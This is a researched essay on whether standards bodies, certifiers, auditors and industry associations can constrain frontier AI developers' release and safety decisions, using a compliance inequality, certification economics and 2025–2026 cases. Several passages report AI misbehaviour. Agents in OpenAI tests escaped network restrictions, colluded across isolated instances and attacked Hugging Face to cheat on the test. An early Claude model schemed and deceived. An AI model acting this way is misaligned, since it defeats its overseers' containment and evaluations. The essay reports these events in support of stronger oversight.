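# Whether private governance bodies can constrain AI developers' commercial strategy

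## What are private governance bodies, and what would it mean for one to constrain an AI developer?

Private governance bodies are organisations outside government that set rules for companies or check that companies follow them. Standards bodies write the rules. Certifiers and auditors check companies against them, and accreditors check the certifiers. Insurers can attach conditions to a policy, and industry associations let firms in one trade agree on common practice. Some of these bodies work with the state. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) describes how the US workplace safety regulator recognises and audits private laboratories that test products for use at work. Others try to use the market in place of state authority. *How to Design Effective Non-State Certification Systems to Harness Markets* (Cashore) traces how activists turned to product labels over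 the past generation to press businesses on sweatshops and environmental damage.

Bodies of most of these kinds now work on AI. People disagree about whether any of them can change the commercial strategy of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Commercial strategy here covers what the company builds, when, to whom and on what terms it releases what it builds, and how much it spends on safety.

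### Standards, audits, certification and accreditation

The blue fish label on a packet of cod belongs to the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit that writes a standard for fisheries. A standard is a published set of requirements against which someone can check a product or an organisation. MSC's covers the state of the fish stock, the surrounding ecosystem and how the fishery is managed. According to MSC's *How we meet best practice*, the council sets the standard but does not assess fisheries itself.

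Separate firms do that job through audits. A team of fisheries experts visits the site, interviews staff, and takes evidence from scientists and anyone else with a stake in the outcome. Carnahan and Phelps give the official definition of an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering records and judging them against requirements. In AI, "audit" usually also means that the auditor sees records that the public cannot.

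If the fishery passes, the firm certifies it. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. Carnahan and Phelps reserve the word for third parties and call a manufacturer's statement about its own product a "supplier's declaration of conformity". A fishery's certificate lasts five years, subject to annual audits, according to LRQA, one of the certifying firms.

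Certifiers and auditors also have to be checked. Accreditation is their approval by a higher body. For the blue label, an organisation called Assurance Services International oversees the certifiers. No higher body oversees the accreditors, and they attest to their own compliance with the international rules for accreditors, though staff from similar bodies sometimes assess one another.

In AI, the best-known standard of this type is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and the IEC published in 2023. It covers the systems companies use to manage AI. ISO does not issue certificates itself; private firms certify companies against the standard, including BSI and LRQA, which also certifies fisheries. National accreditors, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, approve the certifiers. UKAS gave BSI its first accreditation for this standard.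 Audits of frontier developers fall mostly to small specialist groups such as the non-profit METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR received employee-like access at the developer in October 2026.

These arrangements do not yet work together for AI as they do for fish. For the safety of the model itself, auditing is further along than the other three. ISO/IEC 42001 has certifiers and accreditors, but it is a management standard. It covers how a company organises its work, so a company could hold a certificate and still release a dangerous model. Evaluators inside the developers look much more closely at models and the decisions around them, but they have little to check against. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.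 *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits based on deep access to non-public information, treats a meaningful set of standards as a precondition, and recommends an accreditation programme for the auditors.

### The decisions at stake

A developer and a buyer can agree on a price for access to a model without having to consider how the sale affects anyone else. Six kinds of decision matter most here.

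The first is the release date. An early launch wins customers, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off too early to keep a launch on schedule. A flaw that gets through can hurt people who never used the product, such as the owner of a computer network that someone attacks with the model's help.

Testing time is closely related, since testing before release delays sales. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That leaves little time to act on what they find, and it misses problems that occur earlier. Between May and July 2026, before any question of release arose, AI agents in internal training and cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI got around network restrictions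 and compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

Degree of access means who may use a model and which safeguards are switched on. Selling to everyone brings in more money than selling only to vetted customers, but it also gives the model to people who want to commit fraud or break into computers. Their victims have no say in the developer's terms.

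The choice between open and closed weights is harder to judge. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. Publishing them can win a company users and goodwill, but the company cannot take them back, and others can strip out the safeguards. Keeping them closed can be just as profitable, but it also has a drawback for the public, because outside researchers then see only what the developer chooses to show them. Which choice better serves the public probably depends on how dangerous the model is.

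A developer that puts staff and computing power into safety has less of both for other work. If a company cuts spending on information security and a thief copies its model, the harm falls on whoever the thief uses it against. Brundage and colleagues add that careful developers have higher costs, while less careful ones can make similar safety claims for less money, and customers struggle to tell the two apart.

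Product features are the last of the six. A chatbot designed to keep people talking may earn more than one that isn't, and Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. Product features can also harm people who didn't choose the product, such as the user's family or a stranger whose files an AI agent deletes by mistake while doing a task for its owner.

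Profit and the public interest often align. A clean audit may help a developer sell to hospitals or governments, for example, and where it does, the developer needs no constraining. Whether a private body can constrain a developer therefore depends on what happens when profit and the public interest conflict.

### A test for constraint

A private body constrains a developer if it causes the developer to make a choice it would not otherwise have made, and the developer gives something up by making it. The developer might lose revenue, time, a customer or a feature that it would have had without the body. Accepting that loss can still be rational.

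Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar test. They define control as more than the ability to warn, audit, publish or recommend, and argue that the most telling measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge, ahead of how many times somebody ordered a stop. The test here is stricter because it requires a cost, since outsiders often change decisions that the developer is glad to have changed. For example, the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes outside assessors who help developers by supplying expertise they lack or extra staff during busy periods of testing.

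Government testing is a harder case. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart that found safety problems, which the developers then fixed before release. This was valuable, possibly very valuable, but a developer that wants to know about a flaw and fixes it has taken advice. The testing would have constrained the developer if the fix had delayed a launch it wanted to go ahead with, and if it had waited because of what the testers could otherwise do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written by an organisation that does this work, warns that evaluations inside developers may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

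Certification doesn't constrain a company that already meets the standard. The company pays a certifier to confirm that it does, and gains only a certificate to show its customers. A certifier does constrain a company if the company has to drop a profitable practice to get the certificate and would have kept the practice had no certifier existed.

The developer must also change course because of the body. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US Department of Defense project to classify drone video, after employees leaked information to the press and then signed an open letter. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* uses the case to show how workers and the media can influence a company's managers. Google would probably have kept the work without that pressure, but no standards body, certifier or auditor caused it to withdraw.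 The case therefore shows that an AI company can respond to pressure, but it is not evidence that private governance can constrain one.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the launch that would have happened. The best available evidence is a dated plan that changed after an objection, or a rival outside the body's reach that went ahead and did the same thing. A strong body might leave few such traces, since developers would adjust their plans before anyone had to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in counting stops, since many stops may mean vigilant supervision or weak control earlier on. Few visible interventions therefore do not prove that a body is weak. But Rosenbacke and colleagues also call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact," and influence that leaves no evidence should not get much credit either.

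### Legitimacy and leverage

A private governance body can have legitimacy without leverage. It has legitimacy when those affected accept its right to make and apply rules, and leverage when it can make disobeying worse for a developer than obeying. *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance* (Bernstein, 2011) defines political legitimacy as "the acceptance and justification of shared rule by a community" and contrasts it with coercion and inducement, the other two ways of keeping order. Legitimacy in this sense requires more than a good reputation, because people who accept an authority substitute its decisions for their own judgement. Bernstein argues that if they reconsider their support at every decision, there is no authority in any meaningful sense. By that standard, a developer that decides release by release whether to heed its evaluators has not accepted their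 authority.

The international standards organisations have legitimacy but little leverage. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) reports that ISO and the IEC draw on the national standards bodies of 165 member countries, and that their joint committee has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017. Adoption is voluntary, so a developer that ignores these standards loses nothing unless a customer, insurer or government insists on them.

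Mueller and Yoo describe a case that illustrates leverage without legitimacy, though they use it to make a different point. The chipmaker Nvidia designed CUDA, a software platform for running computations on its processors, and for a time advanced AI training was hardly possible without it. CUDA became a standard in practice although no committee had agreed on it and nobody had given Nvidia the right to make rules for the industry. Nvidia is a supplier and does not govern AI safety, but a private body with similar control over something developers needed could impose its terms on them whether or not they, or the public, accepted its right to do so. Such control can weaken over time. Mueller and Yoo mention reports from early 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA for some functions.

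Some private bodies have had both their members' consent and a real sanction. Before the US had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a private clearing house. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house inspected its books and published the results, and it could suspend or expel a bank that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this supervision by agreement among the supervised.

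How much legitimacy matters on its own is debatable. A study of forest certification in *Hard Choices, Soft Law* argues that legitimacy is necessary but not sufficient for a scheme to work, especially when no state backs the scheme with force. The CUDA case suggests that a rule-maker can manage without legitimacy, at least for a while. Still, companies that resent a rule-maker have good reason to look for a way around it. When compliance is expensive, leverage is probably the main reason companies comply in the short term. Leverage depends on conditions such as control of something the developer needs and the ability to detect a breach.

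### Inside and outside the company

The term "private governance body" here excludes a developer's own board, a trust that appoints some of its directors, and an internal safety committee. Their powers come from the company's governing documents, and their members owe duties to the company or hold their posts under its rules. These internal bodies matter a great deal for safety and may be able to do things that no outsider can, such as dismissing the chief executive or cancelling a launch. Evidence that a board stopped a release therefore does not show that a standards body or an auditor could have.

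People who work inside a developer are still outsiders if another organisation employs them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one such case, in which six of its staff worked within OpenAI for four months. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks that frontier developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment depend on the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence more bluntly, by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They found that, as of October 2026, no frontier developer had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

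## When does a developer gain more by obeying than by ignoring a private body?

Suppose a private body asks a developer to delay a new model by a month so that outside evaluators can finish their tests, but the developer would prefer to launch now. Managers who cared only about money would compare what the company gains by waiting with what it loses. Real managers also care about safety and their reputation, but this simplified comparison shows how much leverage a body needs when those concerns aren't enough to make a developer comply.

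### The compliance inequality

The developer complies when

B + pS ≥ C

B is the value of the body's certificate to the developer, and C is the profit the developer gives up by complying. The chance that the body detects and punishes a breach is p, and S is the developer's loss if it is punished. A developer that obeys ends up with B − C, while one that ignores the body gets no certificate and loses pS on average. Obeying is therefore at least as good when B − C ≥ −pS, or equivalently when B + pS ≥ C.

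The term p is the probability that a breach is detected multiplied by the probability that a detected breach is punished. A body that detects seven in ten breaches and punishes seven in ten of those has a p of about one half.

*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. The other figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a new model would add 6% to that revenue, or $3 billion a year. A month's delay would then cost $250 million in sales, which can serve as C for now. If the certificate is worth $100 million and p is one half, S must reach $300 million before the developer prefers to wait.

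The table gives the loss the body would have to threaten for other values of p and for a longer delay, with B still at $100 million.

| Chance of detection and punishment (p) | S needed for a one-month delay | S needed for a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 million | $650 million |
| 50% | $300 million | $1.3 billion |
| 25% | $600 million | $2.6 billion |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

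*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar inequality to companies that handle personal data under Indian law. This version has no B, since the law penalizes breaches but offers no certificate. In the paper's example, compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a sanctioned breach costs 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. The possible loss is 35 times the cost of complying, so compliance pays if the chance of a sanctioned breach is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine. That holds where penalties are already very large. To get the same ratio in the AI example, a private body would have to threaten a loss of $8.75 billion, which few could do.

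Secret breaches are harder to deter than open ones. The inequality applies when a developer that breaks the rules is denied the certificate, but one that hides the breach may get it anyway. It then gets B whether or not it obeys, so B drops out and the condition becomes pS ≥ C, where S now includes the loss of the certificate. In the example, S would have to reach $500 million, and losing the certificate could account for at most $100 million of that. A valuable certificate is therefore better at getting developers to join than at getting them to follow the rules afterwards.

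### What a delay costs

Revenue overstates lost profit because serving customers costs money, mostly for computing power. If those costs took 40 cents of every dollar, the month's delay would cost $150 million in profit, and S would need to reach only $100 million. Some customers would also wait and buy a month later, which would reduce the loss further. Revenue and profit can be far apart. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*; Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Delay still costs an unprofitable developer money, because it pays for training and staff whether or not the model launches, and each month without sales adds to its loss.

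The $50 billion figure is also uncertain. As Forlini explains, an annualised figure is the revenue of a quarter, a month or even a day extended over a year, and OpenAI declined to say how it calculates its own.

Competition raises C because a customer who moves to a rival during the delay may stay there for years. If the delay drove away customers worth 1% of annual revenue for two years, the developer would lose another $1 billion in sales, and the S needed in the original example would rise from $300 million to $2.3 billion. A developer could reasonably fear such losses in the market Forlini describes. OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below its own expectations, while Google was taking market share and Anthropic had gained substantial ground among business customers. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and planning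 to go public in 2027. For such a company, a late flagship model could do more harm by weakening investors' confidence than by reducing sales.

But a launch is not always worth 6% of revenue. The same report attributes the shortfall partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model.

Much of the cost that rivals add would disappear if one rule delayed all developers, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. A body that covers only some developers therefore has to overcome a higher cost C than one that covers the whole field.

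### What a certificate is worth

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as clubs whose members pay to meet a standard and share the club's good reputation in return. One member's use of that reputation takes nothing from the others, but the club can deny it to outsiders, so joining is worth more than doing the same work alone. Outside audits stop members from benefiting from the reputation without meeting the standard.

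Potoski and Prakash tested the idea on ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, using records from 3,709 US facilities subject to air pollution law. Of these, 151 were certified at the end of 2001. After adjusting for differences between certified and uncertified facilities, they estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach of the law by about 25 days a year. Most of that estimated effect depends on the adjustments, because the unadjusted averages are much closer, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Potoski and Prakash also warn that other voluntary programmes may explain part of the effect, and they do not claim that the standard would work if the law were weaker.

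Setting up the management system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to somewhat over $100,000 per facility, though one government official put the figure for large facilities at about $1 million. These sums are small compared with the stakes of a frontier launch, and a reputational benefit large enough to justify them may not justify a cost of $250 million.

Club theory suggests that a private body will struggle to constrain developers in a market with few sellers. Potoski and Prakash observe that when everyone belongs to a club, membership does little to distinguish the better firms. If five developers made all the leading models and all five joined, buyers could not use membership to choose among them. If only the careful ones joined, membership would be informative, but the body would have no hold over the developer that most needed constraining. Something similar happened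 with ISO 14001, where the facilities least likely to join included those that were always in breach as well as those that never were.

Market-driven certification relies on pressure from buyers. Cashore (2002), in *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance*, describes schemes that use the supply chain to make companies comply. For example, a furniture shop refuses uncertified timber, so the sawmill demands certificates from the forest owner. Under the Pacific Institute's (2013) definition, each company along the chain decides whether to follow the rules. Bernstein and Cashore (2007), in *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?*, consider such certification the strongest private alternative to government regulation.

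The furniture shop can refuse because it can buy from other sawmills. A company that depends on a frontier model has few other suppliers and might have to accept a worse model to avoid an uncertified one. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a related problem, in which buyers who cannot easily leave a vendor monitor it less. The vendor can then display compliance while doing little to reduce harm.

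Even so, a small share of buyers could make obeying worthwhile by requiring a certificate. Landymore reports that OpenAI's president said most of the company's revenue now comes from business customers. If annual revenue is $50 billion, that is more than $25 billion. If 1% of that depended on a certificate, over $250 million in annual sales would be at stake, as much as the month's delay costs in the example.

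In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) give a reason why business customers might pay for assurance. They value a risky investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the buyer's expected return, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. A certificate that buyers trust narrows the spread. If a firm expects to gain $10 million from using a model, with a spread of $6 million and a λ of 0.5, the project is worth $7 million to it. If certification cuts the spread to $4 million, the project is worth $8 million, so the firm would pay up to $1 million more for the certified model.

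But the buyer's expected return leaves out harm to other people unless somebody makes the buyer pay for it, so B rewards a developer more reliably for protecting customers than for protecting strangers. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this omission and do not claim that markets alone are enough. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* lists further sources of demand, including government purchasing rules, investors' checks before large investments, insurers' terms, and conditions on importing restricted computer hardware. Several of these together would raise B and would be harder to capture than any one alone. Brundage, though, prefers federal fines, which would raise S.

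### Why a certifier may reveal little

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard. In a simplified example, sellers know the quality of their products, buyers don't, and quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Buyers assume the worst of any product without a certificate. If the certifier approves everything and reveals nothing more, buyers will pay 50, the average quality, for a certified product. Every seller will then pay almost 50 for a certificate, because its product would sell for nothing without one. The certifier therefore takes nearly all the gain without telling buyers anything about quality.

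In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri model sellers who choose how much quality to produce. The certifier then has to reveal some information, because otherwise no seller would spend money on quality, but a monopoly certifier still gives buyers a noisy signal.

A pass mark gives a developer that barely meets it the same benefit as one that far exceeds it, so it gives developers no reason to do more than pass.

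The monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model can dictate terms because sellers have no other certifier to use. If a certifier has only five possible clients, they may have power over it instead, since losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In AI, this would require buyers to prefer the more informative certificate strongly enough to outweigh developers' interest in choosing the easiest verifier.

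### The threat of law

A developer may also obey a private body to avoid government regulation. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries. The threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. Once an agreement had averted legislation, however, governments had only weak control over how firms carried it out, and one industry performed better than the other because their market incentives differed.

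Avoiding a law adds to B only to the extent that the developer's own compliance makes the law less likely to pass. Suppose a law would cost each firm $1 billion. In an industry of a hundred similar firms, one firm's compliance might lower the chance of the law by one percentage point, which is worth $10 million to that firm. In an industry of five, it might lower the chance by twenty points, worth $200 million. This motive should be stronger in industries with few firms, because no firm can expect the others to satisfy the government on its behalf.

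A threat of legislation does not always lead an industry to regulate itself. Meyer describes how self-regulation failed to develop as the theory predicted in intermodal transport, the industry that moves containers between ships, trains and lorries, even though the European Commission's threat to legislate seemed very credible and the circumstances were favourable.

Governments can reward firms as well as threaten them. Coglianese and Nash point out that a government-run programme, unlike a private club, can promise its members relief from burdensome rules, such as fewer routine inspections. Yet the programmes with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. Nash links this to how agencies designed the programmes. Agencies probably ask more of firms when they offer them more.

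### Wanting a rule and keeping it

Some people expect developers to cooperate without much outside pressure. Jade Leung argued in a 2018 talk that AI companies were better placed than states to lead the early governance of AI, because companies know the technology best, see changes coming sooner than legislators do, and already operate across borders. They also have selfish reasons to lead. Badly designed regulation and angry users and employees cost them money, and they need a stable world to sell into. Leung's examples include the firms that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious purposes a couple of years before the practice became US policy.

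This argument has some force. Since C falls when rivals accept the same delay, every developer might prefer a common rule to none. But each would do even better by breaking the rule while the others kept it.

Suppose two developers agree to delay their launches for testing. Each delay costs the developer that makes it $150 million and brings each of the two $150 million in benefits, perhaps by making an accident that would turn the public against AI less likely. If both keep the agreement, each receives $300 million in benefits for a cost of $150 million and ends up $150 million ahead. If only one breaks it, that developer still benefits from its rival's delay and also takes $100 million of the rival's business, so it ends up $250 million ahead and the rival ends up $100 million behind. If both break it, neither gains or loses anything. Each developer is therefore $100 million better off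 breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, even though both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. A private body could remove the temptation with an expected penalty of $100 million, which requires a penalty S of $200 million if the probability p of incurring it is one half.

Developers compete over many releases, so fear of retaliation by rivals might hold an agreement together without any penalty. This works only if breaches are visible and nobody expects one early lead to decide the whole contest. Neither seems a safe assumption for frontier AI. Leung concedes that monitoring compliance well often takes an organisation from outside the industry, and that some companies do not care and "can get away with it".

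### Five conditions for leverage

The inequality and the theories behind it suggest five conditions under which a private body has leverage over a developer.

A developer has more to gain by obeying when the body controls something the developer needs. Otherwise, B is small and S is little more than bad publicity. A body that can only withdraw a logo will probably struggle to impose the $300 million loss in the example, while one that can cut a developer off from a large group of customers might do so easily.

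A developer has more to gain from obeying a private body if that body can detect breaches. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling how people use AI models after training. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only for cases where the organisation running the model cooperates and its users are not highly capable adversaries. A developer with a breach to hide has little reason to cooperate. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* favours independent audit rights because they give an inspector evidence that does not depend on how closely customers watch the vendor.

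A developer has more to gain by obeying when the body is willing to punish breaches. A body that detects every breach but punishes one in ten has no more leverage than one that detects only a tenth of breaches and punishes all of those. Punishing a developer can also hurt the body itself. An association of five developers that expels one may lose a fifth of its fees and much of its claim to speak for the industry. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* concludes that accountability needs "both verifiability and power to act on what is verified".

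A developer gains more by obeying a private body when it cannot easily move to a more lenient one. Suppose a lenient certifier offers a certificate worth $80 million that requires no delay. The strict certificate is then worth only $20 million more than the lenient one, and the S needed in the example rises from $300 million to $460 million. S itself is also likely to shrink, because a body can do little to a developer that has left it.

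A developer is more likely to gain by obeying when a stronger power stands behind the body, such as a government, a court or a company that dominates a market the developer depends on. That power can raise S beyond anything the body could impose alone, for example through statutory penalties. It can also give inspectors access or remove more lenient alternatives. Potoski and Prakash found that facilities the government inspected more often were more likely to join ISO 14001, so even a private standard may get some of its influence from the state. Héritier and Eckert's findings suggest that the stronger power must keep watching the industry after it has agreed to behave.

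A body does not always need all five. If buyers value a certificate at more than the profit a developer gives up to earn it, B alone exceeds C, and the developer will comply without any threat as long as it cannot get the certificate by cheating. If B is less than C, the expected penalty, pS, has to make up the difference. That penalty is zero if the body never detects breaches, never punishes them, or has nothing to take away.

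## Have private bodies changed what AI developers do so far?

Outside evaluators have published hundreds of reports on frontier AI models, but few led to a decision that the public can trace. The broadest count is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. It covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, of which 211 described a possible hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by the developers' own published safety frameworks. The paper classed 179 of these as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate response on the public record to 154 of them (86%). It counted a response only if the company documented a particular step, such as a new safeguard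 or a limit on access, and credited the finding.

That leaves 25 findings with a documented response. The true number of repairs is surely higher, since the count misses any company that fixes a flaw quietly or doesn't name whoever found it. But a documented response doesn't by itself show that a private body constrained a developer, because some of the reports came from governments, and a company may be glad to add a safeguard that requires little sacrifice. Only individual cases can show whether a private body made a developer give something up.

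### Two industry associations

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI as a non-profit in 2016. It has since grown to more than a hundred members, including universities, charities and news organisations, and companies and foundations fund it. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing general-purpose models safely, which recommended more precautions for more capable models and more open releases. Members do not have to follow it. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, writing that it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now was not neutral, since it had resigned, but it had taken part in the work and had no obvious reason to understate its effect.

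Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year, and its members fund it. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a series of technical reports on managing severe risks and more than $10 million in research funding, some of which paid for a test of how much models know about practical virology. All the members have also signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the agreement as voluntary.

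This work may well make models safer, because a developer that hears from a rival about a new way to defeat safeguards can fix its own model before anyone attacks it. But sharing a warning doesn't oblige anyone to postpone a launch, and the Forum has not made its advice a condition of membership. Its report on third-party assessments describes how members use outside assessors "where appropriate", and each company decides when to use them.

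Neither association inspects its members, and neither appears ever to have expelled or otherwise punished one. A company that left would lose a seat at meetings and some goodwill. The associations meet almost none of the five conditions for leverage, but they were probably never meant to. Companies set them up to work out good practice together, and it would be odd to expect those companies to give them a veto.

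### What evaluators see and when they publish

METR has tested frontier models since early 2023. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen of its model evaluation reports up to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with a developer, all covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered Chinese models, without help from their developers. METR accepts no payment for this work but does accept access and free computing credits. It therefore looks most closely at the companies that invite it to evaluate their models, which are unlikely to be the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

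METR published its reports on GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI launched each model. Customers and researchers can still use a launch-day report, but it comes too late to build public pressure for a delay, so any influence METR has on the release must come earlier and in private.

OpenAI gave METR access to the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of June 2026, as well as a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited written reasoning (METR, 2026). It also answered a questionnaire about risk. Ordinary customers get much less. In exchange, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. OpenAI could therefore block publication, and publicity is the main penalty available to an evaluator without legal powers.

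OpenAI's initial restriction of GPT-5.6 is one of the clearest cases in 2026 of an outsider affecting a release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI told the government who they were. METR's post came out the same day, so public alarm over it did not prompt the restriction. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, the company used a framework it had written itself to rate all three models in the family as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology and to judge its safeguards sufficient. The government went further with Anthropic, using export controls to force two of the company's models off the market for almost three weeks that summer, as Lawfare reported in October.

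Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, either inside or outside the company, because it found in testing that the model often schemed and deceived when deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic reported this advice in the model's system card in May 2025 and released a later version that month.

No public evidence shows that Apollo's advice stopped Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model or made it give anything up. Companies train many versions of a model and sell the last one, so Anthropic probably never planned to release the version Apollo tested. Anthropic also reported finding a related problem in its own tests, a readiness to follow harmful instructions, and wrote that later training had largely fixed it. The system card doesn't mention a delayed launch, and it gives Apollo's results only for the early version. Apollo's advice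 may have made Anthropic take the problem more seriously, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing that advice.

### The 2026 testing incidents

Outside evaluators were able to investigate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a serious failure, soon after it happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They report that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack to look for ways to cheat on the test.

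The terms of the investigation show how much a developer controls even when it cooperates. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, including the unauthorised traffic that engineers had noticed in May. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat were also out of scope. The investigators could establish what the agents did, but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should have caught it sooner or whether its remedies were adequate.

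OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the terms. OpenAI limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to thirty extracts, whereas METR had used more than a hundred in a private report to the company. METR states at the front of the report that OpenAI cut nothing else that mattered to the report's conclusions, except where noted. This statement is more informative than silence about redactions, but readers have to trust METR that it is true.

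In a footnote, METR admits that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage others from inviting investigators. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Most inspectors face similar pressure, but few disclose it in print. Unlike a financial auditor, METR has no assurance that the law will require companies to hire somebody next year.

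The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the model they used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for the work.

METR did get OpenAI to allow more visits. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back after they raised questions about how it had put together the data, and again after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI could have refused METR's requests, though, and agreeing to them required little beyond staff time and some further disclosure.

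After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet. All three involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside firm that Anthropic used for evaluations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident in January, which Anthropic did not discover until August.

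Irregular's own environment was part of what went wrong in this case, and the problem went unnoticed for months. People who propose outside evaluation as a check on developers often assume that the evaluator will notice such problems. Three incidents in 141,006 runs don't make Irregular a careless evaluator, and Anthropic shared responsibility for the arrangement. But a firm that runs tests for a developer is a contractor, and its job doesn't automatically include watching over its client. If developers or the public want that oversight, somebody has to ask for it separately and probably pay somebody else to do it.

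Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have found them. They are arguing for a bill in Congress that would license outside verifiers, and they slightly overstate the point. As they note, Hugging Face's security team noticed the attack, and the company could have disclosed it. Their argument fits the Anthropic incidents well, though. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had published, and no auditor or standards body made OpenAI publish or Anthropic look.

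### A proposal for real audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, reports that most evaluators get only the access that any customer has, and that those with more often have only days or at most a few weeks. Contracts are confidential, and developers have substantial influence over what evaluators test, when they test it, and what they may publish. A company may also update the model halfway through a test or allow the evaluator too few queries to finish it. The field probably employs only a few hundred people full-time, including those who work for governments.

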